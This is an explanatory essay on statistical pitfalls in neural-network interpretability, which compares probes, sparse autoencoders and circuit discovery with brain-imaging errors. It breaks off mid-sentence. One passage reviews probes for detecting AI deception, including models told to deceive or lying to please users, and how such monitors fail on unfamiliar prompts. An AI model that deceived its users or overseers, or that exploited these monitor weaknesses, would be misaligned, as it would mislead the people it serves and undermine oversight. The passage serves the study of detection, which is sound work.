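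Even a label that passes a fair test can fail on other kinds of text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". They measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect feature gives 1. The best noise feature in the coin example would score about 0.73 on its own prompts. The living-room feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, and it did not respond at all to the French phrase for "living room".

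*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) rewrote text in Serbian, which has two alphabets, and found that labels failed more often for less-represented languages and scripts. The features did carry some meaning across languages, as versions of the same content shared 39 per cent of their active features, compared with 13 per cent for the baseline.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many published labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases in which text written to match a feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, failed to activate the feature. One feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The researchers chose these cases to show the advantages of their method. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) attributes 43.5 per cent of 100 outputs that had scored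 zero to poor automatic labels. The rate for labels in general is probably lower, because those outputs were all failures.

### Choosing the best layer

A probe study often trains a separate probe on every layer and reports the highest accuracy. Suppose a model has 12 layers, the probe on each layer has a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the test has 100 prompts. Each layer's measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 measured accuracies would be about 7.5 points too high on average. In practice the layers' errors are similar, because the probes are all tested on the same prompts, so the bias is smaller. With 10,000 prompts, the bias would be at most about 0.75 points.

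The remedy is to choose the layer with one set of prompts (validation data) and score it with another. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the difference this makes for six networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They tested each network on three datasets, with trained and with random weights. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the result by an average of 0.034 and by as much as 0.191, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the intermediate layer chosen with the test data seemed better than the last layer, but the one chosen with the validation data seemed worse. For one network, on a dataset whose test recordings came from four people, an advantage of 0.006 over the last layer became a deficit of 0.139.

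Only part of that 0.034 is inflation. Choosing by test score overstates the best layer's score, but choosing by validation score sometimes selects a worse layer, so the best layer's true score lies between the two. Jeon and colleagues found 11 combinations in which an intermediate layer was still ahead when they chose by validation score. They describe their study as exploratory because they adopted the validation rule after seeing their first results.

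In other studies, the choice of layer hardly matters. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) trained probes on a language model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the code it went on to write would pass its tests. The eight layers examined had average AUCs between 0.873 and 0.878. Di Cicco still avoided selection bias by using *nested cross-validation*. He set aside a fifth of the 444 tasks, used the rest to choose the layer and the probe's settings, then scored the chosen probe once on the tasks he had set aside. Over 50 random splits, the average AUC was 0.881. The most frequently chosen layer was chosen in only 16 of the splits, so the study doesn't reliably identify a best layer, though the score itself is reliable.

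*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that the highest score among 12 layers exceeded the score of a fairly chosen layer by only 0.001 to 0.019. Some researchers now design their experiments to avoid this bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks one of 32 layers using only the training data, so the choice can't inflate the results on its evaluation sets.

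A random split can distort a probe's measured accuracy by putting near-copies of a prompt in both the training and test sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of paired prompts that were nearly identical but had opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe gave the test prompt the label of its near-copy in the training set and was right only 24 per cent of the time. Keeping pairs together raised this to 56 per cent. More often, near-copies in both sets share a label, which makes a probe look more accurate than it is.

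Steering pushes a model's activations along a direction, as the refusal study did, and requires choosing a layer and a strength. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned these on five questions from the same set used to build the direction. Five questions give a noisy ranking of the settings, so the top setting's score on them would be a poor guide to how it performs elsewhere.

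The choice of layer can also determine whether there is any effect to report. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered two small models at the middle layer, the usual default, and changed nothing, but steering at a layer picked by his diagnostic redirected their answers. Reporting only the successful layer would be fair evidence that steering can work, but would make it look easier than it is.

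*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) shows that using one fixed setting can understate how well a model does a task. Researchers inserted an artificial signal into a model's activations and asked the model to locate it. The model was right 37.7 per cent of the time at the setting used for the main comparison and 89.6 per cent at the setting that suited this task best. The researchers chose settings on two random seeds, scored them on a third, and stated that they had picked their main setting after looking at the results.

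### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

Testing on held-out prompts from the same source removes the inflation caused by selection, but it doesn't show whether a probe works on anything else. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested how well probes for judging medical facts work when the wording is unlike a textbook's. The AUC fell by an average of 0.160 on the other styles when the researchers chose the layer using only textbook wording, but by about 0.095 when they let the other styles influence the choice. The second method understated the loss by about two-fifths, even though all the tested facts were new to the probe in both cases. An earlier version of the test included facts from the training set, which made the loss look smaller by another 0.042.

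Results vary widely for probes meant to detect lying. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), one study's probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out examples of strategic deception, but another study reported an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, when prompts told a model to deceive.

A probe can score below chance on new prompts if two things always coincide in its training data. Suppose every training prompt tells a model to give the correct one of two answers. The probe can then succeed by detecting either the true answer or the answer the prompt asks for, because the two always match. If a new prompt asks for the false answer, a probe that has learned to detect the requested answer will be wrong every time. Testing on held-out prompts of the original kind would never reveal this. In the paper's artificial task, probes trained on both honest and deceptive prompts had an AUC of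 1.000 at the last layer, while probes trained only on honest prompts scored close to zero.

Other studies find that probes work on some new kinds of data but not others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but did badly when a model was lying to please the user or when the user expected false statements. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) calls the contrast between near-perfect benchmark scores and failure on different prompts the "probe fragility gap".

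In the broadest comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder features against ordinary probes trained on raw activations, using 113 datasets. They chose the settings on validation data and scored the probes on held-out data. They warned that anyone who tried many autoencoders and picked the one with the best test score could be "tricked" into thinking that autoencoders helped. The autoencoder probes beat the ordinary probes on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. They also did worse on eight datasets in which the researchers had changed the wording, language or names.

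Bricken and colleagues earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, using a single dataset and combining information from every token instead of using only the last. When Kantamneni's team also combined information across tokens, the autoencoders' win rate rose to 19.6 per cent, then fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could use every token effectively too.

The study itself involved some selection. The researchers narrowed down the autoencoders by their average test scores, which should have helped the autoencoders and so makes their loss to the ordinary probes more convincing. But the researchers also worked at the layer where the ordinary probes did best, which favors the probes.

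### Circuits and the prompts that found them

A further problem is that researchers usually find circuits with prompts built from one or a few templates. In the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher can change the names and the shop thousands of times without changing the grammar. New prompts from the template can test whether the circuit depends on particular names, but not whether the same circuit handles a sentence with a different structure.

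In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept another 200 for testing. They measured each circuit's *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every part of the circuit disabled.

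They then compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each circuit on the other variant's prompts. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Although 172 of the 272 individual tests succeeded, a circuit's success on its own variant is not enough to call it the circuit for the task.

In one task, a model reads a list of which objects are in which boxes and then has to say what is in a particular box. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The problem depends on the task, since circuits for copying a repeated sequence transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

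A circuit can also score high faithfulness on held-out prompts when it is a combination of two circuits. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. The one they found combined parts of the addition circuit and the boxes circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

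*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that GPT-2 used different circuits for different templates of one grammar task. The paper concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a researcher can always invent another template.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It extracts 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, varying only how common the words are. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Circuits with different connections may therefore do the same job, which can be tested by running each on the other's prompts. This agrees with Rai's result for copying, but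 does not show that circuits for more complicated tasks would transfer as well.

The scoring method, like the choice of prompts, affects how accurate a circuit appears. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each component in it, including connections that the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

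*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) generated many circuits using 100 prompts at a time, then measured how well each performed the task on separate prompts. Sometimes the more faithful of two circuits performed worse. Among such pairs in one setting, the more faithful circuit's performance on the separate prompts was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower.

### Exploration and cheap prompts

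Reusing data is sometimes reasonable when searching for features to study. Researchers don't know in advance which of thousands of features to examine, and a rough label is a good way to decide where to look. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) labels features from their strongest examples but treats the labels as brief aids for the reader, "not as definitive names for model circuits". A wrong label used this way wastes some time but does little other harm.

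Reusing the data is also harmless when the claim is only that an effect exists, as long as the researcher corrects for the size of the search. In the coin example, a Bonferroni correction over 16,384 features requires a correlation of about 0.44, and the best noise feature would fall short of that 95 times in 100. A feature that passed would be good evidence of a real relationship in prompts of that kind. But its correlation would overstate the strength of the relationship, as with the selected voxels.

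The statisticians' survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for such methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. It also notes a lack of consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation generalizes. Judging this is harder than correcting for the size of a search, because it depends on which new prompts the claim is supposed to cover.

Interpretability researchers can collect new data more easily than brain imagers, whose scans are expensive. Running another 10,000 prompts through a small model takes little compute, so there is rarely a good excuse for measuring a feature's strength on the prompts used to find it.

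Labelled prompts can still be scarce. Di Cicco wanted to know whether a model's activations change recognisably when it successfully repairs its own code. Of 266 tasks that the model failed at first, it fixed only 14 on the next attempt, which he concluded was too few to estimate a direction. Prompts written from an existing template are easy to produce in any number, but many similar prompts can miss a flaw, as with the living-room feature, which would have passed a test on a million English sentences.

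## Do different analyses of the same network agree?

A result can hold up on new prompts and still depend on the researcher's choices in the analysis. Brain-imaging researchers have measured how much those choices matter by giving many teams the same data.

### Seventy teams, one dataset

The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, which Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues published in 2020, used brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. According to *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, which describes the project's dataset, some researchers had blamed the field's false positives on analysts' freedom to choose how they analyze data, and the project set out to measure the effect of that freedom.

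Seventy teams received the raw scans, and a cleaned version if they wanted one, and tested the same nine hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they decided yes or no on whether a particular brain region had significant activity related to a particular feature of the task.

*The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary on fMRI, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from 5.7 per cent (4 teams) to 84.3 per cent (59 teams), depending on the hypothesis. On the most evenly split hypothesis, 26 teams said yes and 44 said no, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed 47 per cent of the time. The number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands, and the teams' maps overlapped very little.

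Yes-or-no answers also create disagreement, according to the commentary. Suppose a voxel needs a score of 3.1 to count as active. If one team calculates 3.0 and another calculates 3.2, they report opposite results from nearly identical scores. Across a whole brain, this can make two similar sets of scores look like different maps. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* later combined the teams' results using the full maps of scores from 55 teams, before any threshold was applied.

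Teams do not always disagree this much. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar project that used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen through the scalp. The project received 38 analyses, and at least 80 per cent of the teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about group results.

### Choices in activation patching

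Researchers who study neural networks have similar freedom. In activation patching, for example, they might save the activations from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", paste them one at a time into a run on a corrupted version of the prompt, and see which ones restore the answer "Paris".

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, in line with an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-to-middle layers. With swapped words, the peak almost disappeared. Across the versions they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But on some arithmetic tasks in another model,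 swapping words gave the sharper result.

They also repeated the search for the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". This circuit consists of attention heads, which move information from one token to another in a language model. The two methods picked out different heads, but all of them belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

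The results also depend on the measure of success. One head in this circuit pushes the model away from the right name. After the swap, the model gives that name a probability of only 0.03, so pasting in a harmful activation cannot lower it by more than 0.03. The head's measured effect was −0.022, short of the −0.027 cut-off for counting it as important, so the search using probability missed it. Searches that used the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names, which can go below zero, found it.

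Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words rather than adding noise, and comparing raw scores, partly because noise puts a network into states that never occurred in training. Following their advice removes some of the variation between studies, but researchers still have to choose the prompts and the rule for which parts belong in the circuit.

### Running the search again

A single team can imitate the seventy-team study by repeating its own analysis with small changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for three standard tasks and three small language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

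| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of 20 connections each with an overlap of 0.56 share about 14 connections. With an overlap of 0.80, they share about 18.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. One likely reason is that resampling draws prompts at random with replacement, so each resampled set repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of the originals. It therefore contains less information than a fresh set of the same size.

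Changing the settings had a larger effect, especially on a task in which the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In a one-billion-parameter model, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10, and only three connections appeared in both. Yet the two circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

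On the task about Mary and John, two circuits shared only one connection, but this is weaker evidence because neither circuit explained much of the model's behaviour. Each gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

The instability starts with the individual connections. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2, it varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its average. The faster approximation that most researchers use often raised the standard deviation above the average. Averaging the exact effects over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to about 5 per cent of the effect. But a circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out, so even a small error can change the result for connections near the cut-off. In the same way, applying a cut-off to two brain maps can exaggerate the difference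 between them.

They suggested, as a tentative guideline, that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. Their own circuits averaged well below 0.8.

### Training an autoencoder twice

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so training one twice on the same data is another way to test agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

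Autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model shared 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 features. Those trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had 131,000 features and shared only 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unmatched features still made sense. One responded to "the" and other words common in legal documents, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder would not have found the legal feature or had any sign that it was missing.

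Agreement depends on how researchers build the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more shared features when they trained for longer, used fewer features or chose an older training method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust to the random seed, even though changing the seed changed the text as well as the starting weights. However, it compared only two seeds.

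The features that do not reappear may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. So a list of features may be a poor inventory of what a model represents, even if a core of important features is reliable.

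### Two routes to one output

Some disagreements would remain even with unlimited data and perfect measurements. Suppose a network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the network always returns its input.

A researcher looks for a circuit by setting parts of a network to 0. Part A alone gives the right output every time when part B is set to 0, and B does the same when A is set to 0. The researcher has found two circuits that share no components. Both match the network perfectly, so testing them on more inputs will not show which is right.

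Statisticians call a question *identifiable* if the available evidence can single out one answer. The question of which circuit computes the output is not identifiable here, even with stricter tests.

| Circuit | Works on its own | Removing it stops the behaviour | Has no unnecessary parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | no |

No circuit passes all three tests. Removing A leaves B to do the work, and in the circuit with both, either one is unnecessary.

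Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could also be interpreted as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

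These counts depend on what qualifies as a different explanation. Two circuits that differ by one connection are counted separately, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 different ideas about how the network works. But the two candidate algorithms use different steps, so at least some of the explanations conflict. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations down to one.

It is unclear whether larger networks have the same problem to the same degree. In these experiments, widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once lowered the number, probably because less of the network was idle. A large language model is much wider than these networks and is trained on many more tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

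### Is this the root of false findings?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, written by some of the same researchers, argues that interpretability's problems come mainly from non-identifiable questions. The original salmon result came from an oversight that a standard correction fixes. But the paper argues that a neural network's activations usually do not determine a single explanation, so different methods and settings will keep producing different ones. Explanations that fit the same data can also make different predictions about new data, which would account for poor generalization.

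The paper's remedy is for researchers to specify three things before they judge an explanation:

- the *queries*, meaning the questions about the network that an explanation has to answer, and how much weight each gets
- the *admissible explanations*, such as circuits, linear probes or short algorithms
- the *error measure*, which scores how far an explanation's answers are from the network's

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over the queries. If only one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable.

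In the network with two routes, for example, A and B are always both 0 or both 1 unless a researcher intervenes to set them to different values. The table compares the network's output with four possible explanations.

| A | B | Network's output | "A" | "B" | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
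| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | **Error** | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

If the queries cover only the first and last rows, all four explanations fit perfectly. If they cover all four rows, only "A or B" does. But if the researcher considers only single-route circuits, "A" and "B" are each wrong on 25 per cent of the rows, and more queries won't break the tie. Finding the correct explanation therefore requires a set of candidates that includes it and queries that distinguish it from the others.

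This is harder in a real network, because the number of possible settings doubles with each added component. Thirty components that can each be on or off have more than a billion possible settings, so researchers must choose which queries matter. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and calls its framework tentative.

The diagnosis is only partly convincing, because many of the disagreements have other explanations. Some arise because researchers asked different questions. In the sentence about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the answer into place. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every technique identified all three. They suggest that the first method traces how the model works out which name is repeated, while the second traces where it processes the names themselves. If so, both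 results can be right. The circuits of 28 and 10 connections also came from settings that used different replacements for the deleted activations, so they may partly reflect different questions too.

The network may also process different prompts in different ways. Rai and colleagues found that circuits often failed on variants of the same task. They now group prompts by how the model seems to process them, treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and look for a circuit in each one.

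Other disagreements come from noise or unfinished training. In their study of repeated searches, Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because more data or better approximations might reduce the variation. Paulo and Belrose think their autoencoders differ because training can settle on many different solutions. Those solutions need not be equally good, and longer training increased the overlap between the autoencoders, which suggests that some of the difference was temporary.

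More data helps tell these causes apart. The best match for a coin toss among 16,384 features gets weaker as the number of prompts grows, but A and B will match the network equally well even on a million inputs. Uncorrected testing is enough to explain the coloured cells that appeared when the paper analysed a random copy of BERT. The paper has no experiment that fixes the queries, explanations and error measure and then shows that disagreements shrink, so it does not demonstrate its claim that non-identifiability causes *most* of the field's false findings.

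The argument is strongest against claims to have found *the* circuit or *the* features. It has little force against narrower claims, such as those about how much the output changes when one activation replaces another. The paper accepts that this question has a single answer once the researcher specifies the replacement.

### Networks with a known mechanism

When analyses of a trained network disagree, researchers have no known correct answer to check them against. They can avoid this problem by building networks whose mechanism they already know. For example, a tool called Tracr turns a short human-written program into the weights of a small network of the type used in language models, so the correct circuit follows from the program.

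Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked a set of strict statistical tests on two Tracr networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the proportion of the letter x in its input. They then applied the tests to four published circuits from trained networks.

The first test checks whether the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often. The second removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the network still tracks the full model's. The third looks for unnecessary connections in the circuit by comparing the effect of deleting each connection with the effect of deleting one from a random path that the researchers added.

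| Circuit | Where it comes from | Matches the model | Nothing left after removal | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Copying a repeated sequence | small trained network | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | small trained network | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |

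Despite these failures, the two GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits that contained up to 90 per cent of the model's connections. But they included many unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 per cent of the Mary and John circuit and half of the later-year circuit with little effect on performance. Redundancy may account for some of the other failures, since even a complete description of the network with two routes would fail one of these tests.

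Passing either of the first two tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes if the test finds no clear problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a bad circuit. They supplied the correct circuits for the Tracr networks, so their results show that the tests can recognise a correct circuit, but not that a search would find one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether their search could detect real differences between circuits, because if it couldn't, their copying circuits might only have seemed interchangeable. They trained small networks on two rules, copying a token from earlier in the prompt when given one cue, and ignoring the prompt and answering from memory when given another. By deleting components directly, they confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network in six trained models. Their search then found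 different circuits for the two rules, and those circuits did different jobs. This makes it more likely that the original copying circuits really were interchangeable, though the method could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026.

Experiments with planted features can also explain why autoencoders disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data in which some features took up several dimensions instead of a single direction. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the same few-dimensional space but divided it into different individual features, as two maps of a town can use grids turned at different angles. Matching features one by one, as Paulo and Belrose did, would count these as disagreements, but comparing the spaces that groups of features cover would show that the autoencoders had found the same space.

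## How far does the comparison between brain scans and neural networks hold?

Gerasimov's test with planted features has no equivalent in brain imaging, because nobody can build a living brain to a specification. Researchers have much more control over neural networks. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes networks as closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so he thinks they should be much easier to understand than living things.

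### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

| | Brain scan | Neural network | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | blood oxygen, averaged over many thousands of neurons | the exact value of every activation | measurement error cannot excuse a weak result |
| Repetition | people tire, move and learn | the same input gives the same activations | anyone with the model can repeat the analysis |
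| New data | about $1,000 for an hour of scanning | thousands of prompts at little cost | there is rarely a need to reuse data |
| Alteration | mostly injuries and magnetic stimulation | any activation, in any run | researchers can test causes directly |
| Comparison | other people or other tasks | random, retrained and purpose-built networks | researchers can check a method against a known answer |

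In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out that studying causes inside a neural network is almost the opposite of studying them elsewhere. Researchers know the whole system down to its individual parameters and can change it as often as they like, but the parameters are enormous in number and have no obvious meaning.

Researchers can easily collect more data from a neural network, which reduces random error but not the error from testing on unrepresentative prompts. Suppose a probe is right on 95 per cent of prompts written from a template but only 75 per cent of ordinary text. Testing it on 10,000 template prompts instead of 100 cuts the margin of error from about 4 points to about 0.4, but the estimate is still 20 points too high for ordinary text. Chance is often the bigger problem in a brain study of 15 people, but when a network study uses thousands of prompts,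 the bigger problem is usually which prompts the researcher chose and which explanations they considered.

Brain researchers scan many people because they want to draw conclusions about people in general. An interpretability researcher who runs 10,000 prompts through one model may get a very reliable result for that model, but has still sampled only one model. A claim about language models in general needs evidence from several models, preferably from different developers.

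### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much perfect access to a system helps researchers understand it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor without error, and engineers already knew how the chip worked. Jonas and Kording treated the games as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods.

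"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (Jonas and Kording, 2017) deleted transistors one at a time from a simulated chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, much as neurologists study patients with brain injuries. Some deletions stopped every game, while others stopped only one. The transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program might use, and the three games happen to rely on them differently. A neuroscientist looking at the deletion results might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

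Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel the chip had drawn, as neuroscientists do when looking for neurons that respond to a particular stimulus. Some transistors tracked brightness closely although their function was not directly related to it. When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings. The methods revealed plenty of structure but did not describe how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out.

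This is a problem for Potts's argument, because the chip is also closed, deterministic and man-made. Engineers understand it because they designed each part for a purpose. The designers of a neural network choose how it learns, and its parts acquire their purposes in training. But the study shows only that one set of methods failed on one chip, not that such systems are beyond analysis. A trained network also differs from a chip in many ways. For example, a chip's behaviour depends on a program stored outside it, whereas most of what a network can do is stored in its weights.

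### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that removing part of a neural network can be a misleading test of whether that part matters, because the rest of the network may make up for the loss.

They studied a language model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's *direct effect*, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the raw score of the model's top answer. They also measured its *total effect*, which is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the change run through the rest of the network.

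For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of information they need. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than it had in the intact network. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some of the last layers also normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less when the knockout had already reduced it.

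In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the score of "baseball". Removing it should lower the score by 2 points, but with 70 per cent restored the score falls by only 0.6. A researcher who kept only the parts whose removal lowered the score by at least 1 point would discard this layer.

In the last section's example of a two-route network, both routes were always working, but here the later layer does more only after the earlier one is removed. Removal therefore partly measures how a damaged network behaves. McGrath and colleagues concluded that a small effect from removing a part is not good evidence that the part is unimportant, and that researchers should also look at what changes downstream.

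McGrath and colleagues studied one model on one kind of task, and they removed whole layers rather than the smaller parts that usually make up circuits. They also did not find the cause. Some researchers had suspected *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but this model was trained without it.

### The subspace-patching illusion

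Removal can make an important part look unimportant. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that activation patching can also make an unimportant part look important when researchers patch a direction (a mixture of several activations) instead of a whole component.

Suppose a tiny network has to copy its input, which is 0 or 1. It has three activations, A, B and C, and its output is 2B + C. A copies the input, but nothing later reads it. B is always 0, although changing it would change the output. C also copies the input, and the output reads it.

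Suppose a researcher tests the direction that mixes A and B equally. The researcher runs the network on input 1, measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and patches that value into a run on input 0.

| Run | A | B | C | Output (2B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, patched along A and B | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if the direction carried the input. But the input normally reaches the output only through C. The direction picks up the input from A, which doesn't affect the output, and passes it through B, which the network never uses. Patching A alone changes nothing, and neither does patching B alone, because that replaces one 0 with another. Makelov and colleagues reported the same pattern in real language models, on the task about Mary and John and on factual recall.

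Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad and would also rule out explanations that seem intuitive and desirable. They also thought that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their directions. Still, they said the examples had moved the field forward.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but researchers disagree about how often real cases resemble this example. The question is hard to settle partly because it is unclear when a route counts as unused. B never changes on the two inputs in the table, but a network with more inputs might use it on some of them, and then the direction would not be wholly misleading. Researchers can at least remove the part of a direction that later layers don't use and patch what remains. In this example only B remains, and patching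 it has no effect.

### From an active region to a mental process

Researchers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. The best-known mistake of this kind in brain imaging is *reverse inference*, which Russell Poldrack analysed in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). An experiment usually shows that a mental process activates a brain region. In reverse inference, researchers see that the region is active and conclude that the person was engaged in the process.

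Bayes' rule gives the probability that the conclusion is right:

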